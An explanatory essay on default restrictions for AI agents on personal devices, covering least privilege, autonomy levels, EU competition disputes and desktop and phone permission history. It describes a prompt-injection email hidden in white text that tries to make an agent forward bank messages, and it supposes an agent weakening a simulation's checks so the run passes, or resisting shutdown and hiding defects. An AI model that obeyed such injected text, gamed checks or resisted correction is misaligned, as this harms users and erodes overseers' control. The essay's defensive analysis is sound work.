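# Restricting AI Agents on Personal Devices by Default: Permissions, Governance Infrastructure and Liability

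## What device agents can do and what a default restriction is

A device agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions on a user's computer or phone, using its files, commands, apps or screen. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves the user to act on it, a device agent can rename a file, fill in a form or send a message itself. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, which writes and runs code on a programmer's machine; Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which works with ordinary desktop apps; Google's Gemini assistant on recent Android phones; and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own devices and instruct through messaging apps.

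An agent needs some access to be useful, so somebody has to decide how much it starts with. A default restriction is a limit that applies to an agent until someone with authority, such as a user or employer, lifts it. That person could not lift a ban. The default also covers the many people who never open the settings page and so would never turn on an optional safety setting.

Suppose a user asks an agent to file the receipts in their inbox. The agent has to find the messages with receipts attached, save each receipt in a folder named Receipts, and enter its date, shop and amount in a spreadsheet in the same folder.

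### How a device agent works

At the core of the agent is a loop between a language model and a piece of ordinary software. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop for Codex, and other device agents work in much the same way. For the receipts task it would run as follows:

1. The agent software assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools, standing instructions and some facts about the environment, such as the current folder.
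2. The software sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a reply to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to search the mail for the word "receipt".
3. The agent software executes the request.
4. The software adds the result, here a list of matching messages, to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model returns a reply without a tool request, such as a note that the receipts are now in the folder.

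A single request from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, describes a model that operates a computer only through the developer's application. The application receives each request from the model, turns it into clicks and keystrokes, and returns a screenshot or a line of text. A developer can therefore put a limit in the prompt, where the model will usually follow it, or in the application, which enforces it whatever the model produces.

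Codex uses both a prompt and a sandbox to restrict its agent. The prompt lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when to ask the user for permission. The sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's commands can reach, but it covers only the command tool that ships with Codex. Tools from other suppliers, which users attach through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, have to enforce their own limits.

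Anthropic's toolset lets the model return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Because a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn, Anthropic tells developers in its documentation that if they want a person to confirm consequential actions, they should check before each one.

### Four ways in

The oldest way for an agent to act on a device is through files and shell commands, the typed instructions programmers use to run a computer. An agent with a shell can do nearly anything the user could do by typing, and it uses the same tool to move a receipt into a folder as to delete the folder. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of access in OpenClaw, alongside access to the browser and other apps.

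App interfaces are narrower because agents can call only the functions that an app's developer chooses to publish. A mail app, for example, could offer a function that saves an attachment but none that empties the mailbox. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes AppFunctions, Google's version for Android. In its example, a user asks Gemini for pictures of their cat and gets them from Samsung's photo app without opening it.

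Where no such interface exists, an agent can control the screen by taking screenshots, finding the buttons, and clicking and typing like a person. On a Mac, according to Anthropic's documentation for its programming agent, Claude Code, this requires two system permissions: Accessibility, which lets the agent click, type and scroll, and Screen Recording, which lets it see the display. Screen control works in apps whose developers did nothing to support it, and it exposes whatever is visible to the agent.

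The last route is through connected accounts. The user signs in to a service such as Gmail and grants the agent a token, a digital key that lets it act on the account over the internet. The token's scopes, or permissions, determine what the agent can do.

Many products combine these routes. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, the agent tries a connected service first, then the browser, and finally the screen. Anthropic gives speed and reliability as the reasons for this order. The order also tends to go from narrower to wider access, although a connection to an entire mailbox already gives broad access.

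### Inherited authority, least privilege and default deny

The receipts task needs very little access, but an agent that runs under the user's full account, with the mailbox connected, could reach much more.

| | What the task needs | What the agent could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Reading the messages that contain receipts | Every message, and the ability to send and delete in the user's name |
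| Files | Writing to the Receipts folder | Every file the user can open, change or delete |
| Commands | None, or one that saves a file | Any program the user can run or install |
| Other apps and websites | None | Any open app, and any site where the browser is still signed in |
| Credentials | One limited token for the mailbox | Browser cookies, and keys to other computers and services |

The difference between what an agent can access and what its task requires comes from inherited authority, which is access the agent has because it runs under the user's account, not because anyone granted it for the task. Security researchers often call this "ambient authority". *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks in web and desktop apps. The test machine exposed more than 400 system calls (the basic requests a program can make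 of the operating system) and over 100,000 files. People and agents doing the tasks used roughly a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than the machine exposed. Open-ended work might range more widely than these self-contained benchmark tasks. File counts also don't measure sensitivity, and one file of browser cookies can matter more than thousands of holiday photographs.

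Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the access its current task needs. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that the scope should change as the task moves on, and that any wider access should require explicit authorisation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) splits the principle into five levels, which are easiest to follow on the receipts task:

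- the agent has no tool for sending mail (the tool inventory)
- it uses the tool for saving attachments only once it has found a receipt (the invocation)
- that tool accepts the Receipts folder as a destination and no other (the argument)
- the mail search returns the matching messages and leaves out the rest of the mailbox (the data)
- a helper agent that reads the amounts gets the receipts and no access to the mailbox (the delegation).

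Existing permissions are often too coarse for this. In its Gmail documentation, Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible, but none of the scopes it lists covers only receipts. One exposes the headers of messages without their contents, which might be enough to find receipts but not to save them. Programs that have to read the mail usually use a scope covering all messages and settings. If the user also wants filed messages moved out of the inbox, the agent needs a wider scope, which also lets it compose and send mail.

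Programmers face a similar problem on GitHub, a site for storing code. One common type of token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository the user can access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives this example and cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases, so a developer who grants a broad set of tools cannot count on the model to choose the least privileged one that would work.

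Default deny means refusing any access that has not been explicitly granted. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out this design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which says a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. Under default deny, the receipts agent starts with no access, and someone grants it the mailbox and the folder. The alternative is to grant access to everything except listed items, which works only if the person writing the list thinks of every dangerous case.

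The rule is hard to apply to an agent, as it is to older programs. Permissions belong to what Saltzer and Schroeder call a principal, the entity that a system authorises and can therefore hold accountable. An agent that runs as the user is not a separate principal, so the operating system checks its actions against the user's permissions, which allow almost anything. Denying the agent by default requires some way to tell its actions from the user's.

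### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It happens because, in the agent loop, the software adds each tool result to the same prompt that contains the user's request. For example, anyone can send the user an email that looks like a receipt but contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest messages from the bank.

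*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the weakness to the models themselves, which do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. On this view, an outsider who succeeds with prompt injection gains whatever authority the agent inherited.

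*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three conditions that together make prompt injection dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with or act on outside services. An agent filing receipts cannot avoid the first two, but its permissions determine whether it meets the third. If the agent can neither send mail nor open web addresses, a malicious message might cause it to misfile something, but it has no obvious way to pass the bank's messages to a stranger.

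Developers have made prompt-injection attacks much harder. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and attackers with 15 attempts had a 2.0% success rate in a more general test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. Email is outside content, and attackers can send as many emails as they like.

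### Five possible defaults

"Restricted by default" can mean at least five different things.

1. Not available. The product or device does not offer the agent to this group of users. Anthropic's help page states that its Team and Enterprise plans have no access to screen control.
2. Installed but switched off. In Claude Code, screen control is off until the user finds it in a menu and enables it, once for each project.
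3. On, with access limited to named folders and apps. The receipts agent can open the mail app and write to the Receipts folder, and the software refuses everything else.
4. On, with approval for each risky action. The agent files receipts without interruption but stops for a yes or no before it deletes a message. Google has designed Gemini to alert users in this way before it makes a purchase in another app.
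5. On, with an automated reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. The reviewer would let the agent save a receipt and block an attempt to forward the bank's messages. Anthropic's screen control has a partial relative of this: classifiers scan screenshots for prompt injection and steer the model to check whether an instruction really came from the user.

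Real products mix them. Screen control in Cowork is off by default. Once the user turns it on, the agent asks before using each app, and Anthropic blocks some sensitive apps from the start, such as those for trading and cryptocurrency. Within an allowed app, avoiding risky operations depends heavily on the model's training, which Anthropic warns is not perfect. The agent can also open an app the user never allowed it to use, for example by clicking a link in an email that opens Chrome.

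Keeping an agent off by default protects people only until they turn it on. A user with a pile of receipts to process will turn it on, and after that the limits on what the agent can access and do matter more than the default setting.

### Who can set a default

The maker of the operating system can set a default for every agent on the device. On Android, an agent needs a particular permission before it can find or call the functions that apps publish, as Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains. The agent's developer decides which features are on by default and which apps are off limits. An employer can set a default for its staff. According to OpenWork's *Use desktop apps*, the agent can control Mac apps only if the organisation has enabled the feature, and once the Mac's own permissions are granted, there are no further approval prompts for each chat or window. The law can require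 all three to set a default, or make whoever fails to do so liable for the harm.

An agent can do only what all of these layers permit, but each layer suits a different kind of limit. A Mac's Accessibility permission applies to a whole program, so it can't allow an agent to file receipts while blocking it from emptying the inbox. The agent's developer can set that limit, but only for its own product. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers tie permissions to the current task. It also recommends that deployers, who put the agent into service, decide when the agent must seek fresh authorisation and keep it from having excessive access to the machine. The deployer may be a company's IT department, but on a personal laptop it is often the user, who may not know they have these responsibilities.

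### Five levels of autonomy

How much an agent may access is separate from how closely a person follows its work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. It names five levels after the role left to the user and illustrates them with one computer-using agent whose model, tools and request stay the same throughout. The receipts task can illustrate the levels in the same way.

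| Level and user's role | Control the user must have | The receipts task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Planning the work, and starting or approving each action | The user opens a message and asks the agent to save that receipt. |
| 2. Collaborator | Taking over or handing back work, with a shared view of progress | The user and the agent divide the inbox and work through a shared list. |
| 3. Consultant | Giving detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | The agent does the filing and asks how to separate business from private spending. |
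| 4. Approver | Approving consequential actions, and setting conditions for when the agent must ask | The agent files everything and stops only if it is stuck or wants to delete a message. |
| 5. Observer | An emergency off switch | The agent files receipts as they arrive, and the user can read the log or shut it down. |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable agent can still run at a low level. They propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised and still have little agency.

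A default that requires approval for risky actions holds an agent at the approver level of autonomy or below, whereas one that limits the agent to named folders and apps reduces its agency without setting its level of autonomy. An agent that handles receipts and can read mail and write to one folder, but contact nobody, might reasonably run with the user as an observer. Feng and colleagues think the risks of the observer level outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they allow that careful development may be justified where a closed environment keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world.

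## Arguments for and against restricting agents by default

A default decides who has to act. If an agent starts out restricted, a user who wants it to do more has to grant the access. If it starts out open, a user who wants it to do less has to take access away. The case for starting restricted has four premises:

- most users keep whatever setting they get
- some of the harm an agent can do is irreversible, and some falls on people who never agreed to its use
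- nobody can hold the agent itself to account
- the developer can judge the risk better than the user can.

### The case for restriction

The choice of default matters only if many users leave it in place. If everyone opened the settings page and chose for themselves, the default would make no difference beyond the minute each of them spent there. Whether users keep a default depends on the setting. They have little reason to change one that never interrupts them, but a strong reason to change one that stops them from finishing a task.

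Some of an agent's mistakes can't be undone, even though they look the same to the agent as ones that can. If the receipts agent saves a file in the wrong folder, the user can move it, but nobody can recall bank messages that the agent has forwarded to a stranger. A mailbox also contains messages from other people, who had no say in whether an agent should read them. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe how an attacker who hijacks an agent can use the stolen information to damage the user's finances or reputation, and then to choose further people to attack.

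Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises as users cede more control to an agent. They describe a five-step scale. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses which tools to use, and then which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They gathered product marketing, surveys and research on agents, sorted the promised benefits and feared harms by the value at stake, and asked how each changes along the scale. Inaccuracy, for instance, gets worse because a wrong answer can become a wrong choice of tool and then a chain of errors. Assistance to the user improves. They conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and that semi-autonomous ones offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Their method shows whether risks rise or fall along the scale, but not how often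 agents cause harm or how much harm they cause.

The conclusion's scope depends on their definition of a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent such as Codex writes and runs new code, but in a sandbox it arguably doesn't meet the definition, because its code cannot exceed limits set beforehand. On that reading, adding a restriction can turn an agent they think nobody should build into one they would accept.

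The premise about the developer's judgement is only partly right. A developer has attacked its own agent thousands of times in testing and sees failure reports from many users, while each user sees one dialog box. Florian Schaub, who studies usable privacy at the University of Michigan, similarly notes in Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code. But the developer doesn't know what is in this user's mailbox, whether there is a backup, or how much the filing is worth to her. It also profits when people use the agent more. Because the developer can better estimate the chance of a failure and the user can better judge how much harm it would do, it makes sense for the developer to choose a default that the user can adjust.

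### Accountability asymmetry

When an organisation gives an employee authority over something important, it relies partly on the employee knowing that they could lose their job or professional standing if they misuse it. That knowledge influences their decisions. An AI system has no job or standing to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry, meaning that the people and institutions around the system bear the consequences of a bad action, while the component that selected the action bears none.

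DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, gives the example of an agent assigned to fix a failed physics simulation. It can read the logs, change the settings and resubmit the job. Loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that flagged the problem might make the run finish, but either change could hide a real physical error. A scientist tempted by the shortcut knows they may personally face consequences. A model might predict the damage just as accurately and still take the shortcut, if the deployment rewards finished runs strongly enough. Engineers can repair the system afterwards by retraining the model or shutting it down, but this does not deter the model when it acts.

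One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot or a medical device accountable either. The law holds people and companies responsible for the product, and it could do the same for agents. DeBardeleben accepts much of this but replies that liability affects an agent only through choices its deployer makes in advance, so it has to take the form of preventive controls. Without them, liability determines who pays but does not constrain the agent's actions. Another objection is that penalties might deter future systems that care about their own continuation. DeBardeleben answers that such a system might also resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority.

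The asymmetry exists for all software. A backup script has no career at stake either, but nobody worries about it because its author fixed what it would do. The argument matters more for an agent, which chooses its actions under uncertainty, though how much it matters depends on what the agent can do. DeBardeleben thinks the difference from a human may be negligible for an assistant that only reads and summarises. The more an agent can alter, and the harder its changes are to reverse, the more its operators should require before they trust it. For the receipts agent, that would mean letting it save copies freely but tightly limiting its ability to send or delete mail.

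DeBardeleben lists seven controls to check before granting an agent authority: narrow tools, a sandbox, independent approval of sensitive actions, logs that nobody can alter, a rule that the agent stops when its authorisation is unclear, a way to halt and reverse its work, and continued testing. The checklist helps identify which missing control would make a particular delegation too fragile, and DeBardeleben does not propose withholding all access until every control exists. A research laboratory has staff to approve actions and read logs, but a person using an agent on their own laptop has to do both while doing something else, so more depends on limits that work without supervision.

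### Lost work and discarded protections

Restricting agents prevents them from doing some useful work. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could compare prices, manage subscriptions or challenge an unfair charge. It could also help people switch between services that companies designed to be hard to leave. Mitchell and colleagues agree that more autonomous agents offer more assistance, so the two sides disagree about how much risk is worth accepting for it.

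The natural reply is that most such tasks need only some access. To challenge a charge, an agent needs only the bill and a way to contact the company, and a default that grants those two things barely inconveniences the user. This doesn't work when the available permissions are too broad. Some Gmail scopes, for example, open a whole mailbox to an agent looking for receipts, so the user has to grant too much access or go without the agent's help.

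Strict defaults can also backfire. After ten interruptions, a user may approve the eleventh request without reading it, a habit known as approval fatigue, or may turn the protection off for good. DeBardeleben concedes that a system that blocks uncertain actions will sometimes be annoying, but thinks the annoyance is often preferable to quiet damage. That is true only while the protection stays on. The objection applies most strongly to restrictions that rely on asking the user. An agent that has no means of writing outside the Receipts folder doesn't ask for permission to do so. The objection also applies to all-or-nothing switches, because a user who needs one more folder should be able to grant access to it without opening the whole disk.

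### The right to delegate

Some critics object to restriction on principle, whatever it costs in lost work. If a user may do something herself, they ask, why should anyone stop her from having an agent do it? Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for the access that agents get to websites and other online services:

- Delegation: a user who is entitled to a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent acting for her, with a strong presumption against blocking the agent.
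- Transparency in both directions: platforms disclose which agents they block and why, and agents identify themselves and whoever authorised them. Where the user could have visited anonymously, the agent need only show that somebody authorised it.
- Proportional restriction: a platform may limit agents only to address concrete risks, and by the least restrictive means that works.

The argument for delegation is that an agent exercises the user's rights and so needs none of its own. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient, where blocking the relative also blocks the patient. They acknowledge the objection that platforms may already forbid users to lend an account to a friend, but reply that the friend might otherwise have paid for a subscription, whereas the agent would never have been a customer. They consider the agent closer to a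 browser, and argue that a website shouldn't make access depend on which browser someone uses.

They wrote the principles for online platforms but think the same ones apply to other kinds of digital access. On a personal device, the conditions of the delegation principle favour a restricted default, even though the user is entitled to every file she owns. The principle protects an agent that has its own credentials and stays within a scope the user authorised. An agent that inherits the user's whole account has no separate identity, and nobody set its scope. Until the device can distinguish the agent from the user, a restricted default is closer to real delegation than an open one. A default that the user can lift doesn't take away her right to delegate, but a limit that only the platform owner can lift may do so.

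Pattison and colleagues reply to Mitchell and colleagues that they advocate bounded agents with duties to their users, not "unbridled" autonomy. Given those conditions, the two positions are closer than they first appear, and the remaining disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Mitchell and colleagues want less autonomy because the risks grow with it, while Pattison and colleagues want whoever restricts an agent to justify the restriction.

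The justification for a restriction has to pass a three-part legal test: the restriction must serve its stated aim, no gentler measure may achieve the same aim, and the drawbacks must not outweigh the benefits. Evidence of a concrete risk can come from incidents, audits, or safety tests that establish a credible way for harm to happen, but speculation doesn't qualify. Fraud prevention, server costs and the privacy of third parties are legitimate grounds, but locking in customers and protecting a company's own agent from competition are not. Prompt injection meets the evidence requirement, so a default that stops an agent from sending mail while it reads messages from strangers would probably pass. A ban on all agents on the device would probably fail because narrower measures exist.

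### Siri AI and the Digital Markets Act

The objection that platform owners use safety to shut out rivals is being tested in the European Union. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU competition law for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires the maker of a designated operating system to give other companies the same access to the system's features that its own products have. The maker may take measures to protect the system's integrity if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them.

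On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant that can read a user's messages and act across apps. The same day, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) announced that Siri AI would come to Macs in the EU with that year's software, but not to iPhones or iPads. According to Apple, regulators read the Digital Markets Act (DMA) as requiring Apple to give any rival assistant nearly unlimited access to the device, including the power to send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's continuing control. Apple said it had designed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, that would let rivals use the same capabilities safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI at once and phase in the intermediary over 18 months.

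The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, disputes this account. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier telling reporters that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stops Apple from launching new products. Regnier said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* repeats that Apple proposed no concrete way to comply, and adds that rivals' access would depend on the user's consent.

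Both sides have interests beyond safety. Apple (2025) had recommended repealing the whole act nine months before the dispute, and the Commission has to enforce the act against a company that opposes it. The case for restricting rival assistants depends on whether they are more dangerous than Apple's own. Siri AI reads private data, takes in text from strangers and can send messages, so it meets all three conditions that make prompt injection dangerous. Apple maintains that its architecture contains the risks better than a competitor's might. Apple had not released the product when Scientific American covered the announcement in June, so no independent researchers had tested that claim on the released version. A temporary limit on less protected rivals could be proportionate if the claim is right, but if it is wrong, the same risk would justify restricting Siri AI too.

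The dispute remained unresolved in the summer. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke by video on 30 June, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) reported on 18 August that Apple still had no clear timetable for bringing Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU. Macs are unaffected because their operating system is not designated under the law.

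### Conditional access on Android

On 16 July, the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) announced binding measures that give competing assistants equal access to features that Google's Gemini uses. A user could then have any of them book a taxi through an app. Users should see the changes from July 2027.

Google may refuse five of the features to an assistant until it has a certificate, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on the publisher's competition-law blog. The five include screen automation, access to the data that apps store on the phone, and the ability to take actions inside other apps. To get a certificate, the assistant's developer must show, among other things, that the assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The regulator's decision therefore amounts to default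 deny for rival agents, and it comes close to a rule of no device access until the safeguards exist.

The weakness is that Google, or a body it approves, certifies Google's competitors. Google can also suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of serious harm to users, and it chooses the body that hears appeals. Wolters Kluwer's analysis objects that phrases such as "adequately hardened" give the Commission nothing it can test, and that the five features are nearly the same ones a rival most needs. It also finds the decision at odds with the Commission's earlier ruling on Apple and connected devices, which said a gatekeeper may not justify limits merely by claiming that outsiders cannot be trusted. One explanation it offers is that the Commission considers agents riskier than headphones and smartwatches.

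Requiring a certificate could still satisfy the proportionality test if an independent body issued it against published tests and Gemini also had to pass them. The safety argument would then apply to every agent according to how well its developer protects it, regardless of who the developer is.

### An illustrative calculation

A restricted default is worth having only if the harm it prevents outweighs the lost work it causes. The numbers below, for an average user over one year, are invented to show which quantities matter.

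| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that an agent with open access causes serious harm | 1% |
| *H* | Size of that harm | $20,000 |
| *r* | Share of the risk that remains under the restriction | 20% |
| *L* | Value of the tasks lost to a user who keeps the restriction | $60 |
| *u* | Share of users who override the restriction | 30% |

Under an open default, the expected cost is the chance of harm times its size:

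*p* × *H* = 1% × $20,000 = $200

Under a restricted default, users who override face the full risk and lose no tasks. The rest face a fifth of the risk and lose $60 of work:

*u* × *p* × *H* + (1 − *u*) × (*r* × *p* × *H* + *L*) = 30% × $200 + 70% × ($40 + $60) = $130

The restricted default saves $70 per user. In general, it is cheaper whenever (1 − *r*) × *p* × *H* is greater than *L*, meaning that the harm it prevents would cost more than the lost tasks are worth. The share of users who override the default reduces the size of the gain or loss but doesn't affect which default is cheaper.

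A restricted default can do more harm than an open one if overriding it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose the only way to lift the restriction is a switch that also turns off protections an open default would have kept, so that everyone who uses it faces twice the risk they would under an open default. The restricted default then does more harm overall once more than a third of users override it.

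| Change from the starting values | Open default | Restricted default | Point at which the answer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $130 | |
| Lost tasks are worth $200 | $200 | $228 | $160 of lost tasks |
| Chance of harm is 0.2% | $40 | $60 | A chance of 0.375% |
| The victim can undo 90% of the harm | $20 | $51 | 62.5% of the harm undone |
| Overriding doubles the risk, and half of users override | $200 | $250 | One third of users |

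The calculation also shows that a default can be better than open access even when a ban is worse. If 30% of users are heavy users who would each lose $500 of work under a restriction, and everyone else would lose $60, a ban costs an average of $232 per user, more than open access. A default that the heavy users override costs $130, assuming that overriding it adds no risk.

Irreversibility affects the decision through *H*. With a good backup, restoring a deleted folder takes an hour, and a 1% annual chance of that doesn't justify a restriction that loses $60 of work. A leaked medical letter can't be made private again, so the same restriction can be justified even if the chance of failure is no higher. This supports DeBardeleben's view that limits should depend on how hard an action is to undo.

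Irreversible harm also makes an overly open default a worse mistake than an overly strict one, and nobody knows *p* well for agents that change every few months. An overly strict default costs each user who keeps it $60 a year until someone relaxes it, but tightening an overly open one does not recover the $20,000 that each harmed user has already lost. A developer unsure of the risk therefore has reason to start with the restriction even when its best guess slightly favours open access, provided it revisits the choice as evidence comes in.

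The calculation so far counts harm to everyone, but a user deciding whether to lift the restriction may count only harm to herself. If $15,000 of the $20,000 falls on people whose letters were in her mailbox, her own share is $5,000, and the restriction saves her $40 of expected harm for $60 of lost work. She is then better off lifting it, even though the total expected harm to everyone outweighs the work she saves. A default that the user can lift by herself is therefore a weak safeguard against harm to others. Pattison and colleagues consider the privacy of third parties a legitimate ground for restriction, so even their principles allow for a limit that she cannot remove by herself.

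## What desktop and phone permission systems teach

Saltzer and Schroeder called default deny "fail-safe defaults", a name that reflects how mistakes come to light. If an entry is missing from a list of permissions, someone can't work and complains until it is fixed, whereas nobody notices an entry missing from a list of prohibitions until someone misuses the gap.

Two more ideas in the 1975 paper matter for agents. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, according to *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides on the paper. Confinement means letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing that data. An agent that reads a mailbox is a borrowed program in this sense.

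Operating systems have applied these ideas unevenly ever since. Their makers and outside researchers have also measured how people respond to the restrictions.

### Unix accounts and sudo

Unix-like operating systems, including macOS and Linux, protect users from one another. Every file has an owner, and every program runs under the account of the person who started it. When a program tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks whether that account is allowed to open it. An account called root bypasses nearly all of these checks.

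Account-based desktop permissions assume that a program does what its user wants. On a laptop with one owner, separating accounts protects little, because every program she starts can read all her documents.

Sudo lets an ordinary user run a single command as root. Bob Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer wrote it around 1980 at the State University of New York at Buffalo, according to Sudo's own history file. The user types "sudo" before a command and enters a password. The program checks a list of who may run what, runs the command and logs it. According to an archived page from the Sudo project, administrators used it instead of leaving a root session permanently open to anyone who reached the keyboard.

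After a user enters the correct password, sudo accepts further commands without it for five minutes, and each command restarts the five minutes. By default, sudo keeps a separate record for each terminal window, according to the Linux manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*. This design relies on the same person typing in that window until the time runs out. An agent running commands there could issue dozens of them as root before then.

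Sudo is also a poor fit for most agent tasks because it protects system files and other people's accounts, not the user's own documents. The receipts agent can delete every document its user owns without a password.

### Windows User Account Control

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) in Windows Vista because most people worked with full administrator rights. Fathi, then the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, wrote in the post *User Account Control* that 75% of machines had a single, all-powerful account. Developers relied on those rights, and much of their software failed without them.

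Under UAC, an administrator who logs in receives two tokens, which record what a program may do. Programs normally run with the weaker one. When a program needs the stronger one, Windows switches to a "secure desktop", which malicious software can't imitate, and asks the user to approve. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* explains that a program can declare the level of access it needs in a file called a manifest. Each approval covers one running program, and according to Microsoft's Vista documentation, other programs can't use the token without a prompt of their own.

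Fathi published figures from customers who had agreed to send Microsoft data. In Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one prompt, and 775,312 different applications and tasks produced prompts. By August 2008, only a third of sessions included a prompt, and the number of applications and tasks producing them had fallen to 168,149. Part of the fall came from people installing less software as their machines aged, but developers had also responded to the restriction by rewriting programs that requested administrator rights they never needed. A count of blocked attacks would not include this benefit.

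The effect on users was less encouraging. They approved 89% of prompts in Vista and 91% after its first major update. Fathi worried that people were clicking out of habit. The approval rates don't prove this, since someone who has just opened an installer should say yes, and Microsoft's figures don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared. A redesigned prompt raised this to 83%, but people who understand a prompt may still answer it wrongly.

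Microsoft responded by reducing the number of prompts. It announced that the standard setting in Windows 7 would prompt users only when programs tried to change the computer, not when users changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft has since designed a stricter model, described in *Administrator protection*. Windows would ask about every administrative action, create the token that grants administrator rights under a hidden, separate account, and destroy it when the program closed. Microsoft included the feature in an October 2025 update, then withdrew it and promised a later release. Some older programs rely on having administrator rights all the time, and Microsoft advises against using the feature on machines that need certain developer tools.

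### Android's list at installation

Phone systems are built on a different assumption, that an app may not act in its user's interests. Android gives each app its own user account, in effect using the Unix protections between users to separate apps. An app starts with access to its own files and needs permission to use the camera or read contacts or text messages.

Until version 6, Android showed users a list of permissions before they installed an app, and they could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether the list informed users. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements. They also met 25 users in a coffee shop and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security.

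About 17% of survey respondents said they had looked at permissions during their last installation. Researchers watched a similar share do so in person, 4 of the 24 people whose installations counted. Ten of those 24 didn't know the permissions list existed. Asked what three permissions allowed, 8 of 302 survey respondents answered all three correctly. Large category headings misled some of them. For the permission under "Services that cost you money", 30 people understood that the app could place phone calls, and 27 thought it could charge their credit card.

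Three participants volunteered that they used to read the permission list but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suggest warning fatigue as the reason, since about 90% of apps showed a warning.

The comprehension score was strict, and about half of the answers included at least one correct choice. The survey also relied on memory, and the observed group was small. Neither part measured how often people who skipped the permission list installed an app they would have refused if they had read it. A fifth of the observed group could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues thought this minority might protect the rest by posting warnings in reviews, which nearly everyone read. Reviews would work less well for agents, because one user's review can't show what an agent will do in another user's mailbox.

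### Accesses that users would have refused

Users also can't tell from a list at installation when or how often an app will use its access. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified Android 4.1 to log each time an app used a permission, and gave 36 people phones with this software to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. Three quarters of these requests came while the user had no sign that the app was running.

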